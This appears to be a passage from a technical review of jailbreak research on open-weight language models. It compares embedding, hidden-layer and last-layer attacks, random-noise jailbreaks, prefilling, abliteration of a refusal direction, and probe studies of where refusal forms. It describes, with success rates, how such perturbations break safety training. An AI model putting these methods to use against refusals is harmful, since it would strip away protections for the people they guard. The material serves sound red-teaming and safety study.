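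Even if J_l is perfectly invertible, the embedding change that matches a hidden-state attack isn't necessarily simple. Suppose an attacker changes the hidden state at one position in layer 3. An embedding change at that position can reproduce the hidden-state change, but attention in the first three layers also spreads its effects to later positions. To match the original attack, the attacker must also adjust the later embeddings to cancel those effects, unless the changed position is the last one.

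The two attacks also differ in timing. An attacker who changes the prompt's embeddings normally does so once, whereas Gu and colleagues renew their perturbation before every token. To imitate their attack at layer 2, an embedding attacker would also have to alter the embedding of each token the model generates. Gu and colleagues' early-layer success rates would therefore differ from those of ordinary embedding attacks even if layers 1 and 2 did nothing.

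### What the first layers do to an embedding

The first update that a model adds to the embedding is substantial. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports that models are extremely sensitive to the removal of their first layer, and infers that this layer is better understood as an extension of the embedding than as a normal layer. This is clearest in the Pythia models, a family of open research models whose attention and feed-forward blocks run in parallel on the same input. The first feed-forward block therefore receives information about only the current token, and acts as a second lookup table after the embedding matrix.

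The layers that follow join pieces of words together, which researchers call detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier work, which found that early layers build a single representation of a name such as "Beats Music" from its separate tokens. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) traces the process in twelve models. In layer 1, a few attention heads carry a weak signal from the preceding token to the last piece of the word, and the feed-forward block combines that signal with the piece already there. Detokenization is concentrated in the first 6–30% of the layers, which would be roughly layers 2 to 10 of a 32-layer model. Its depth depends on how the model encodes token order, not on the model's size.

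An attack at layer 6 may therefore act on whole words, while an embedding attack acts on word fragments. This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. Removing the first layer shows how much the model needs the update u_1, whereas the argument depends on D_1, which is how much u_1 changes when its input changes. If the layer added the same enormous vector to every hidden state, removing it would be disastrous even though D_1 would be zero and every perturbation would pass through unchanged. The real first layer's update depends on the token, but removing the layer still doesn't measure D_1. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* describes the combining step as a continuous transformation, so small changes to its input produce small changes to its output, but an attacker may not be able to reverse it.

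One sensible correction is to treat the output of layer 1 as the model's real input. Attacks on layers 2 to 4 should then resemble attacks on that output more than they resemble attacks on the raw embeddings. Anyone with the weights could check this by estimating how much J_l stretches different directions on ordinary prompts.

### Matching the budgets

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) uses the usual embedding budget, which lets each token's embedding move anywhere within a ball of radius ε around its original value. The early layers turn that ball into a different shape.

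Suppose J_l stretches changes in one direction fivefold and halves them in another. An embedding attacker with a budget of 1 can move the state at layer l by 5 in the first direction and by 0.5 in the second. A hidden-state attacker with a budget of 1 at layer l can move it by 1 in either. Each attacker can reach states the other can't, so which one looks stronger depends on which direction weakens refusal. Expressing the budget relative to the length of the hidden state doesn't remove this mismatch, because it rescales the ball of allowed changes without changing its shape.

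J_l describes only small changes, but Gu and colleagues add vectors with the same norm as the hidden state. For changes this large, we need to know whether any input embeddings would produce the perturbed state. A layer is invertible for changes of any size if its update always changes by less than some fixed fraction of the change in its input. Normal training does not enforce this condition, and layer 1 is a likely place for it to fail.

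### Embeddings that match no text

An embedding attack changes the model's input, but the altered input usually does not correspond to any prompt. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives only 50,000 points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so an optimiser that moves freely through that space has almost no chance of ending at one of them.

Schwinn and colleagues place extra vectors after the request and adjust them until the model is likely to begin its reply with a compliant sentence. They leave the request's embeddings unchanged because they expect that changing them would degrade the text of the reply. With vectors fitted to each request, the attack succeeded on every request for all of their safety-trained models except Vicuna, where the lowest rate was 99.4%. They detected refusals by keyword and counted a request as broken if the attack worked at any stage of the fitting.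 This counting rule has the same effect as the any-layer rate and raised one of their figures from 68.5% to 100%.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that unconstrained attacks like these produce embeddings that do not correspond to words. Replacing each vector with the nearest real token usually destroys the effect. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) finds that the distance to the nearest tokens is often larger than the error the attack can tolerate. Optimising the attack to withstand random noise did not solve the problem. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) uses optimised embeddings defensively, to hide a developer's instructions. Projecting these embeddings back to tokens recovered hardly more of the original instructions than a random baseline did, and most of the recovered tokens were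 the random ones the optimisation had started from.

*Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) reports a jailbreak that changes the request's embeddings so little that their nearest tokens are still the original ones. Converted back to text, the attacked prompt is identical to the request that the model would normally refuse.

These results show that the nearest text doesn't reproduce an embedding attack, so a high success rate at layer 1 or 2 isn't a reliable estimate of what a user could achieve by typing. The results don't rule out other text, since a quite different string might have a similar effect at a later layer.

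### Random noise in the embeddings

In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) attacked models without optimisation. They added random Gaussian noise once to the embeddings of the whole prompt and let the model generate its reply as usual. If the reply wasn't harmful, they drew new noise and tried again. They tested six models on the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 sorted the replies into safe, unsafe and degenerate, and the researchers read every reply it labelled unsafe.

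| Model | Requests answered without noise, 20 tries (%) | Requests broken within 20 noise draws (%) | Most draws needed for any request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 100 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13 | 93 | 160 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16 | 100 | 14 |
| GLM-4-9B | 56 | 100 | 8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97 | 100 | 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 99 | 100 | 12 |

The noise attack had a 100% success rate on every model. This means little for SmolLM3 and Mistral, which answered nearly every request without an attack. On Qwen, the attack needed extra draws to reach 100%. It succeeded on 93% of requests within 20 draws, while three of the five rival attacks reached between 94% and 96%. The Llama result is much stronger evidence that the attack works, because Llama refused 92% of the requests without an attack, yet the first success took only 1.8 draws on average.

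The scoring is also generous, since a reply counts as unsafe if it supplies even part of what the request asked for. The study lists eight cases in which noise alone succeeded and every rival attack failed. Seven of them request medical or investment advice, where people could reasonably disagree about whether an answer is harmful. The study also cites a request about harassment and one about violence.

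The noise was often large. The researchers estimate that it was 6% to 240% as long as the embeddings, depending on the model, and they call it remarkable that the models could still follow the request. Geometry probably explains part of why they could. Suppose an embedding has 4,096 entries and the noise is twice as long as the embedding. In any single direction, the noise has a standard deviation of 2/√4096, or about 3% of the embedding's length. Two unrelated embeddings of equal length lie about 1.4 lengths apart, so the noise would have to move the vector 0.7 lengths towards another token, or more than 20 standard deviations, before that token became the nearer one. The original token is therefore still the closest, even though the noisy vector is far from every token in the vocabulary.

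This doesn't explain why refusal fails while the model can still understand the request. As the noise grew, the share of unsafe replies rose to a peak and then fell. At high noise, many replies were gibberish, endless repetition or text in another language, though the model still refused some requests.

The study shows that random noise can break refusals at the input as well as at the intermediate layers where Gu and colleagues applied it, as the equivalence argument predicts. But this is weak support because the two attacks differ in which positions they disturb and how often. A proper test would apply identical noise, at the same relative size and positions, to the embeddings and to each of the first few layers.

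### Fort's experiments on reach

Quantitative work on how an early change can reach every later token goes back to Fort (2023). *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* examines how much output an attacker can control by changing the vectors at a few positions just after the embedding layer. The attacker optimises a perturbation P for the first *a* positions so that the model produces an exact sequence of *t* chosen tokens. Fort drew both the contexts and the target sequences at random from the vocabulary, so the experiment tests answer forcing without harmful requests or refusals.

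For each *a*, Fort found the target length t_max at which the attack worked half the time, and it grew in proportion:

t_max = κ · a

The constant κ is the number of output tokens that one controlled position can dictate. Fort estimated κ at about 119 for Pythia-1.4B, and at 128 after adding runs in which the attacker could change only some entries of each vector.

Fort explains this by counting bits. One position in this model holds 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits in total. Picking one token out of about 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so picking 128 tokens takes about 2,000 bits. The attacker therefore uses about 16 bits of input for each bit of output. If that ratio were the same for all models, κ would be proportional to the width of the hidden state.

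| Model | Width of hidden state | Output tokens per controlled position (κ) | Input bits per output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

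Within the Pythia family, κ stays between 15 and 25, and Fort calls it surprisingly constant. But κ differs by a factor of three among Pythia-1.4B, Phi-1 and Phi-1.5, whose hidden states have the same width. It therefore depends on something in addition to width, perhaps the training data.

The result most relevant to depth is that attention evidently carries an early change a long way. In Pythia-70M, Fort placed ordinary tokens between the attacked position and the forced output. Adding up to 100 made no visible difference. With 2,000, close to the longest text the model can handle, attacking one position at the very start still controlled about 8 tokens at the end.

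Fort also compared these perturbations with replacing real tokens. In Pythia-70M, an attacker had to replace about 8 input tokens to force one output token, while one freely chosen vector forced 24. One vector therefore controlled about 200 times as many output tokens as one replaced token, mostly because a vector can take far more values. Per bit, replacing tokens was more efficient, needing 8.3 input bits for each output bit, compared with 21.7 for vectors. Fort attributes this to training, which prepared the model to respond to tokens and not to arbitrary vectors.

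Fort ran detailed experiments only at the embedding layer. The paper mentions exploratory trials at deeper layers and says the attack "works equally well" there, but gives no figures. Even with figures, the claim would be hard to use, because Fort put no limit on the size of the perturbation. An attacker with no limit can replace a position's entire state at any layer, which removes the differences in budget that the equivalence between layers depends on.

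### Embedding and latent attacks on the same models

Che and colleagues provide the closest thing to a controlled comparison, in experiments on 65 models whose hazardous biological knowledge they had suppressed with eight methods. Their embedding and latent attacks targeted the same fixed opening line of a biology test, used a single perturbation for all questions, capped its length, and took the same number of optimisation steps. But the embedding attack perturbed the embeddings, while the latent attack perturbed layer 5 of 32. The researchers scored each attack by how much it raised the model's accuracy on the test.

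Like the latent attack, the embedding attack tended to succeed on the models that were most vulnerable to prompts. The five prompt-based attacks correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.78 to 0.97. Correlations involving the six tampering attacks were more varied and generally weaker, but four of those six alter the model's weights, so this provides little evidence about the embedding and latent attacks in particular. A cluster analysis grouped attacks mostly by how they work, and prompt-based and latent attacks were closer to each other than two kinds of fine-tuning were to each other. Three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation across all 11 attacks.

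These results are consistent with embedding attacks and early-layer attacks exploiting the same weaknesses, but the 65 models are mostly successive checkpoints from eight training runs, so they amount to far fewer than 65 independent cases. Che and colleagues do not treat their p-values as formal tests. The correlations were weaker for confidential attacks by the UK AI Security Institute, and only pruning and harmless fine-tuning remained clearly predictive.

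The embedding attack may also be more informative than the latent attack. Che and colleagues looked for the sets of three attacks that best predicted a model's worst result under prompt-based attack. The embedding attack appears in two of the top five sets, including the best, and the latent attack appears in none. This is only weak evidence, because the five sets performed almost equally well.

The experiment compares an embedding attack with only one early layer, layer 5. That layer may also be a special case, because it lies inside the defence in about a third of the models. Two of the eight suppression methods retrained layers 5, 6 and 7, and a third altered layers 3 to 6. In those models, a perturbation at the output of layer 5 passes through only the last one or two modified layers, whereas a change to the embeddings passes through all of them.

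### Early changes that later layers undo

An early change can reach every later token, but its effect may not last. Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025), in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, trained a simple classifier at each layer to distinguish harmful from harmless requests by their hidden states. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, these classifiers were more than 95% accurate from the third layer onward. The researchers then optimised prompts to make the state at layer 5 look harmless, without targeting any other layer. The prompts succeeded at layer 5, but within a few layers the classifiers classified the state as harmful again, and the model refused every time.

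Adding a vector directly to the hidden states had a similar outcome. The state moved away from refusal at the layers where the researchers intervened and drifted back between those layers. Winninger and colleagues suggest that the intervention creates states no text could produce and that later layers correct them, possibly through "homeostatic mechanisms".

A simpler explanation would also fit. The harmful words are still in the prompt, so each later layer can attend to them again and push the model towards refusal, without any mechanism for detecting or repairing the damage. Perturbing the states at the harmful words as well as at the end of the prompt would help separate the two explanations, because later layers could then recover less from those words.

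The finding is consistent with the equivalence argument. If an embedding change and a layer-5 perturbation produce exactly the same state at layer 5, everything downstream is the same, including any recovery. But the finding undermines the assumption that an attack has succeeded once a classifier gives the desired result on an early state, because the classifier measures only one of the state's thousands of directions and the later layers use all of them.

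Recovery could also explain why Kirch and colleagues' early-layer steering had little effect on most of the safety-trained models. Random noise as large as Dubey and colleagues used may succeed where such steering fails because it damages the vectors of the harmful words, leaving later layers with less information about those words.

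## Why attacks on late layers approach direct control of the output scores

Winninger and colleagues found that later layers can undo a perturbation made at layer 5. After the last layer, only the normalisation step and the unembedding matrix remain, so no later layer can undo an attack there. Its effect on the output scores follows from simple algebra, and attacks a few layers earlier should have nearly the same effect.

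### Changing which word wins

If an attacker adds δ to the final state h at the last position, the scores become

logits = W_U · norm(h + δ)

Let w_r be the row of W_U for a word that opens a refusal and w_c the row for a word that opens a compliant reply. In models that normalise by the root mean square (rms), the compliant word leads the refusing word by

lead = [(w_c − w_r) · h + (w_c − w_r) · δ] / rms(h + δ)

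Normalisation also multiplies each entry by a learned constant, which can be folded into W_U. The denominator is always positive, so the numerator alone determines which of the two words scores higher. For a δ of given length, the attacker's term is largest when δ points along w_c − w_r. Anyone with the weights can compute that direction by subtracting one row of W_U from another, with no optimisation.

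A toy model has four entries in its hidden state and three words in its vocabulary. The state is (3, 1, 9, 3), whose root mean square is 5, so the normalised state is (0.6, 0.2, 1.8, 0.6). The attacker adds δ = (−2, 2, 0, 0), which changes the state to (1, 3, 9, 3) and happens to leave the root mean square at 5.

| Word | Row of W_U | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
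|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" (as in "I cannot") | (5, 0, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 70% | 1.0 | 9% |
| "Sure" | (0, 5, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 9% | 3.0 | 70% |
| "The" | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1.8 | 21% | 1.8 | 21% |

The state has length 10 and δ has length 2.8. A vector half as long would produce a tie, so any δ in this direction longer than 14% of the state's length makes "Sure" score higher than "I". The information that earlier layers computed about the request is still present in h, but the attack outweighs it when the model converts h into a word.

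Random noise is much less efficient, because it is almost perpendicular to any direction useful to the attacker. If the threshold were also 14% in a real model whose hidden state has 4,096 entries, noise as long as the state would put "Sure" ahead of "I" only if its component in the required direction were about nine standard deviations above average. Noise also shifts the scores of all the other words in the vocabulary, so when it displaces "I", the replacement will usually be an unrelated word. Noise of this size also lengthens the state, so normalisation shrinks the existing gaps between scores to about 70% of their size. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.4 has the same effect on the gaps, because every score is divided by the temperature before the softmax.

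One published result seems to contradict this. In the sweep by Gu and colleagues, random noise worked best on the base version of Qwen-2.5-7B at layer 27 of 28, probably the last. It worked nearly as well one layer earlier, so the last layer may not be special. A base model also has no stock refusal that scores far above other openings. Several openings are probably about equally likely, so a modest change in the scores can change which one the model picks. The original replies to these requests were all safe, but perhaps only because the model went off topic. Sampling several replies from the undisturbed base model would show how often they are harmful without an attack.

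### Which positions still matter

The architecture also limits which positions a late attack can use. What follows is a derivation, not an experimental finding.

If an attacker changes the state of an early prompt token after layer l, the last position can pick up that change only through attention in layers l + 1 to L. In a 32-layer model, that leaves 30 layers after layer 2, two after layer 30, and none after layer 32. Replacing the final-layer state of every prompt token except the last with random numbers would therefore leave the next-token probabilities unchanged.

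Changing the last layer's output at the last position directly affects only the next token. When the model computes later tokens, attention in each layer uses the states that entered that layer at earlier positions, and the last layer's output does not enter any layer. A one-time attack at the last layer can therefore influence later tokens only through the token it produced.

Such an attack is therefore equivalent to prefilling, in which someone writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. The attack's success rate cannot exceed that of the best one-token prefill.

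If an attack changes the hidden state once, after the last layer, it can influence later tokens only through the word the model emits. If the change comes one layer earlier, attention in the last layer can also read the altered state for every later token. After layer 16 of 32, 16 layers of attention can read it. The lasting influence of a one-time attack should therefore shrink as the attack moves to later layers. An early attack can still fail because later layers correct it before the first word appears. A late attack produces the intended first word, but the model computes the next token from unaltered states that still contain the harmful request, and it may then refuse.

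### Once, or before every token

An attacker can prevent that recovery by adding δ again before each token. At the last layer, a repeated vector acts as a bias on the scores, changing each token's score by roughly the same amount at every step.

In the toy model, δ moves "Sure" from 2 points behind "I" to 2 points ahead. If the attacker adds δ at every step, "Sure" gets the same boost each time, and the reply may become "Sure Sure Sure". A fixed vector therefore has to be strong enough to change the opening but weak enough to leave the rest readable. Computing a new vector for each token avoids this problem, but the attacker is then choosing the reply word by word.

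A perturbation in the middle of the network may avoid the trade-off, because later layers can turn the same vector into different words in different contexts. This could partly explain why late-layer steering had so little effect in Kirch and colleagues' experiments, which repeated the shift at every step and required coherent sentences.

The derivation predicts that as attacks move to later layers, the success rate of once-only attacks will fall towards that of a short prefill. Repeated attacks at these layers should reach any success rate the attacker wants if the vector changes, and should increasingly produce garbled text if it is fixed.

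Gu and colleagues found that when they perturbed models repeatedly, the any-layer and peak-layer success rates both rose as they allowed longer replies, though less smoothly for base models. They also used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the perturbed model's next-token probabilities were from the unperturbed model's. The divergence rose steadily along the reply at every injection layer, and they conclude that the effects of the perturbation accumulate.

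The measurements don't establish that conclusion, though it may be right. The model appears to have generated a separate reply in each run. Once the replies differ by one word, the model is processing different text in each run, and the probabilities can drift apart even if the attacker does nothing further. An attack at the last layer could produce the same rising curve, even though altered states at that layer don't carry over from one token to the next. Longer replies also give the model more room to say something harmful, which would raise the success rates without any accumulation.

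Qi and colleagues avoided the first problem by comparing chat and base models on the same fixed harmful answers. Repeating the perturbation experiment on fixed text would show whether the hidden states themselves accumulate damage.

The sweep also doesn't cleanly separate the effects of one disturbance and repeated disturbances. In an appendix, Gu and colleagues describe a general attack on any set of tokens, with a layer and a vector for each, but they report no comparison between sets. Their pseudocode for the gradient attack alters only the state of the prompt's last token, and they call the method "single-step", whereas they add the random noise before every token. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, a gradient attack applied once had twice the peak success rate of repeated noise on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and one well-aimed disturbance at a good layer would be enough. But "single-step"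 may only mean that the attack computes one gradient. A direct test would apply the same vectors to the same requests at every layer, once and repeatedly, with a prefill as the baseline.

### Answer forcing

Suppose an attacker requests a fact that the model never learned. If the attacker knows the fact and controls the last layer, they can force the model to output it one token at a time. A judge reading the reply will record a success, even though the model supplied at most the grammar.

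Direct control of the output scores is the extreme case of answer forcing. Answer forcing can also happen at early layers, as Fort showed by changing vectors just after the embedding layer to make models output strings of random tokens. But Fort needed an optimiser to find those vectors, while an attacker at the last layer can read the required direction off the unembedding matrix.

A milder form is common in jailbreak experiments. Many attacks optimise for a compliant opening sentence, and some scoring rules come close to counting that sentence as success. For attacks fitted to a single request, Schwinn and colleagues base one of their measures on the first optimisation step at which the target reply appears. They also point out that their keyword test for refusals counts a nonsensical reply as harmful if it lacks a refusal phrase, and a harmful reply as harmless if it happens to contain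 one. A late-layer attack that forces only "Sure, here is" could score very well under such rules, even if the model then declined to help.

To judge more than the opening of each reply, the researchers rated replies with toxic-bert, a classifier for toxic language. Attacked replies were significantly more toxic for three of the four models, but not for Vicuna. On Llama 2, replies were also toxic more often when the attack had made the target opening more likely. This is some evidence that a forced opening goes along with harmful content. However, toxic-bert mostly detects explicit language and often missed subtler harm. The researchers also did not check whether the replies were correct, or whether pushing a model towards agreement causes it to make more things up.

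The first of Che and colleagues' two safeguards is a universal perturbation, a single vector shared by many biology questions. That vector can't encode a different answer to each question, so a rise in accuracy has to come from the model's own knowledge.

That reasoning is weaker for jailbreaks, because a universal vector can force the same compliant opening, such as "Sure", on every request. The researchers' second safeguard addresses this by scoring replies to harmful requests with StrongREJECT, an automatic grader that assesses whether the content actually complies. Late-layer results need both safeguards, because the grader alone would also give high scores to harmful text that the attacker had supplied through a vector fitted to that request.

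In *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of prompt-based jailbreaks, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) exclude prefilling, which forces the opening of a model's response, so that their results reflect the model's own behaviour rather than outside manipulation. By the same standard, an attack applied only once at the last layer would not count as a jailbreak. They also warn that two attacks with similar success rates may exploit different weaknesses. In a layer sweep, for example, attacks at a middle layer and at the last layer may each succeed 40% of the time for very different reasons.

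### When a forced opening leads to real compliance

A weakness of the strict view is that the model has still complied if forcing its first few words makes it write the rest of a harmful answer on its own.

Qi and colleagues used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 to write harmful answers to their 330 instructions, then prefilled chat models' responses with the first few tokens of each answer and let the models continue. As they supplied more tokens, the rate of harmful output rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. They call the underlying problem shallow safety alignment, meaning that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, so a model that gets past them behaves much like its base version.

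Their fine-tuning results suggest the same thing. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and found that its next-token probabilities changed most at the start of the reply. After six training steps, the attack success rate had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Starting replies with a fixed, generic opening has had a weaker effect on newer models. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) started every reply with the same compliant sentence. On the BeaverTails benchmark, the share of harmful replies rose from 15% to 30% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, from 16% to 37% for a 3-billion-parameter one, and from 13% to 20% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On AdvBench, the share for the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 5% to 10%.

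The gap between the two studies could be explained partly by the prefills. Qi and colleagues took theirs from answers to the specific request, so they already contained some of the harmful content, unlike a generic sentence. Differences in the models and judges could also contribute. But for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these figures suggest that an attack applied only once at the last layer would achieve little, since forcing one word is unlikely to work better than supplying a whole sentence.

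The AdvBench figure is also a useful baseline for attacks on other layers. On the same model and 100 requests from the same benchmark, random noise at the best layer succeeded 41% of the time, about four times as often as the generic opening. The comparison is rough because the judges differed and the noise acted throughout the reply, but it suggests that noise in the middle of the network does more than replace the first words of the reply.

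Kuo and colleagues compared prefilling with abliteration, which edits the weights to remove the refusal direction. Abliteration succeeded on 85% of BeaverTails requests for the 8-billion-parameter model. That figure counts a request as a success if any of 96 combinations of layer and strength worked, whereas prefilling had one attempt per request.

Another test used a version of the model that a defence called SEAM had trained to resist harmful fine-tuning. With a single combination chosen in advance on separate data, abliteration succeeded on 58% of BeaverTails requests, against 6% for the prefill. On HarmBench, it succeeded on only 8%, against 10% for the prefill. Changing the model's internal state usually beat changing its opening words, but how much better it does depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets.

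If shallow training is the problem, training that reaches further into the reply should weaken late-layer attacks applied only once. Qi and colleagues trained models on replies that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. This made the models differ more from their base versions at later tokens, and they often resisted prefilling and similar exploits better. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) reports a method that runs during inference and spreads the change evenly over all token positions. Its tests include prefills of three lengths on Llama-3.2-1B.

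*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead keeps the safety decision near the start of the reply. The model first writes an assessment of the request, then a decision token that determines how it answers. It differs from an unaligned model throughout the assessment, most strongly around the decision, and then less and less. According to the paper, this removes the single weak point that a refusal prefix creates. However, the decision token may be a new weak point if an attacker can alter the last layer. If the attacker forces the token to its permissive value, the model continues into the part of the reply where it behaves almost like the unaligned version.

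None of these defences should help much against an attacker who computes a new last-layer vector for every token. Training can change h and W_U, and therefore which vector the attacker needs, but no later layers remain to counteract that vector.

### Reading words out of the middle layers

Late layers are also close to the output in a sense that researchers can see without perturbing them. Applying the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to an intermediate state gives a score for every word, as if the model had stopped at that layer.

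Schwinn and colleagues combined their embedding attack, which perturbed only the input, with decoding from several layers. At each step of the reply, they read the most likely word from each of these layers but passed only the last layer's word back into the model, so the words from intermediate layers had no effect on what the model did next.

One study tested embedding attacks on a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On 55 questions about the books, the original model answered 34.5% correctly and the altered one 3.6%. The best attack raised the altered model's score to 30.9% with all layers decoded and 25.5% with only the last decoded. Decoding every layer instead of only the last added three correct answers for five of the six versions of the attack, and five correct answers for the other version.

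Part of this small gain comes from the scoring. A question counted as answered if the right answer appeared in any decoded text, so decoding more layers gave more chances of a correct answer. The last layer produced the most correct answers, and the first 16 of the 32 layers produced none. On TOFU, a benchmark about invented content, decoding all the layers made no considerable difference.

Changing how the software chose words from the output scores recovered almost as much as changing the input. The researchers sampled 100 answers per question at a temperature of 2, choosing each token from the ten with the highest scores. The forgetful model gave the right answer at least once for 27.8% of the questions. An attacker who controls only the output scores can therefore recover knowledge missing from the model's usual first answer, although 100 attempts also make a lucky guess more likely.

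No answers can be read from the first 16 layers, perhaps because they haven't formed yet, or perhaps because the states hold them in a form that the unembedding matrix can't read. Either way, the argument about directly moving word scores doesn't apply in those layers, because a push along a word's row of the matrix has no reliable meaning until later layers transform it. Lombardo and colleagues' measurements place that change in roughly the last fifth of the network, which is the final six or seven layers of a 32-layer model. A perturbation should begin to act like a choice of words in those layers.

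## Where in the network harm is recognised and refusal takes shape

An attack on the last layer can replace the first word of a refusal without touching anything the model has already computed about the request. Researchers have tried to locate that earlier computation without relying on attack success rates. They have trained classifiers on hidden states, deleted and rescaled layers, and erased single directions from the residual stream. Their answers range from the second layer to the last, partly because the studies measure three different things:

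1. The model represents that a request is harmful. Its hidden states differ consistently between harmful and harmless requests.
2. The model settles on refusing. Its hidden states make a refusal the likely outcome, whatever words the refusal will use.
3. The model produces the words of a refusal. The output scores favour an opening such as "I cannot".

When a chat model receives a harmful request, it usually recognises the harm, settles on refusing and produces the words of a refusal. Comparing ordinary harmful and harmless requests therefore can't separate the three, but unusual cases can. The model that refused Kim and Kim's balloon question settled on refusing although the request was harmless. When Qi and colleagues made a base model begin its reply with an apology, the refusal came after those words.

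### What a probe can read and what the model uses

Information is decodable at a layer if a simple probe can recover it from the hidden states there, for prompts outside the probe's training set. A model uses information if changing that information changes the model's behaviour, and a model may not use everything that is decodable.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) give an example of decodable information in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*. They merged three public sets of harmful requests, had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write ordinary ones, and sampled 500 prompts, keeping 30% for testing. At every layer of models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they trained two small classifiers to distinguish harmful from ordinary requests using the hidden state at the last position. After the first few layers, the classifiers were more than 95% accurate on both chat models and base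 models, including the base model Llama-2-7B. A probe can therefore detect harmful requests from Llama-2-7B's hidden states, even though Qi and colleagues found that the model usually answers them.

Arditi and colleagues provide an example of used information. They took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and, for each layer and each closing marker of the chat template, subtracted the average harmless state from the average harmful one. This gave one candidate vector per layer and position. On separate prompts, they tested how well each candidate removed refusal when erased and caused it when added, and kept the best one that left other behaviour largely unchanged. If r̂ is that vector scaled to length 1, erasing it from a state x means subtracting the part of x that lies along it:

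x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The researchers removed the vector at every layer and token position in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Before the removal, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Afterwards, they refused far less often and produced unsafe answers. Adding the vector at a single layer made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma-7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

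The experiment shows that refusal depends on this direction, but not where in the network the dependence arises, because the researchers erased the direction at every layer. They added the vector at only one layer, but they chose that layer partly because adding the vector there worked.

Erasing the direction also works less well on some models than others. On the HarmBench benchmark, a permanent version of the edit succeeded on 78% to 84% of requests for three Qwen models. For Llama-2-7B, it succeeded on 79.9% without the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, but on only 22.6% with it. The prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, which may elicit refusal in a way the edit doesn't block. Further analysis by Arditi and colleagues suggests that the prompt's wording isn't the whole explanation, and that the model families may differ in how they respond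 to system prompts generally.

### One refusal direction or several

Later work has found several distinct refusal directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety, for tasks beyond the model's ability, and for requests that are too vague. The directions for safety and content policy are more similar to each other than to the rest. Yet steering along any of the directions produces much the same trade-off between refusing more and wrongly refusing harmless requests. Erasing a direction leaves other components of refusal in place.

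The paper explains this with sparse autoencoders, which split a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The autoencoders show a core of features common to all the kinds of refusal, plus others specific to each kind that shape its style. This fits the distinction between whether a model refuses and how it words the refusal, since one mechanism could determine whether it refuses while several influence the wording.

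*Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of safety across languages, summarises work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found cones containing infinitely many directions, each of which can control refusal.

If refusal depends on several directions, a random vector is only slightly more likely to disturb it. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has about 3.5% of its length in a given five-dimensional subspace, compared with 1.6% along a single direction. Random noise that breaks refusal therefore probably does more than cancel a refusal direction.

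### How early harm becomes readable

Zhou and colleagues also trained their classifiers to sort prompts into three classes: ordinary requests, plain harmful requests, and harmful requests inside jailbreak prompts. Chance accuracy is about 33%. These are some of the results, with layers numbered from zero:

| Model | Classifier | Embeddings (%) | Layer 0 (%) | Layer 2 (%) | Layer 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
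| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Linear | 31.3 | 85.3 | 98.0 | 99.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Linear | 31.3 | 75.8 | 91.1 | 99.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Small neural network | 32.9 | 98.7 | 98.9 | 99.6 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Linear | 31.3 | 72.2 | 82.2 | 97.1 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | Linear | 31.3 | 39.1 | 88.4 | 99.8 |

Accuracy on the embeddings is at chance because the last position always holds the same template marker. At the next layer, the small neural network was at least 97% accurate on all ten models tested.

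A single layer can extract little of a request's meaning. Its attention can only bring a weighted mixture of the prompt's word vectors to the last position, so the classifiers probably detect vocabulary at first. Jailbreak prompts also tend to have distinctive wording, such as nonsense suffixes or nested stories.

The researchers trained the classifiers to treat jailbreaks as a separate class, so high accuracy shows that the hidden states of jailbreaks are distinctive. It doesn't show that they still resemble the states of plain harmful requests. This matters for the researchers' conclusion that jailbreaks leave the model's early judgement of harm intact.

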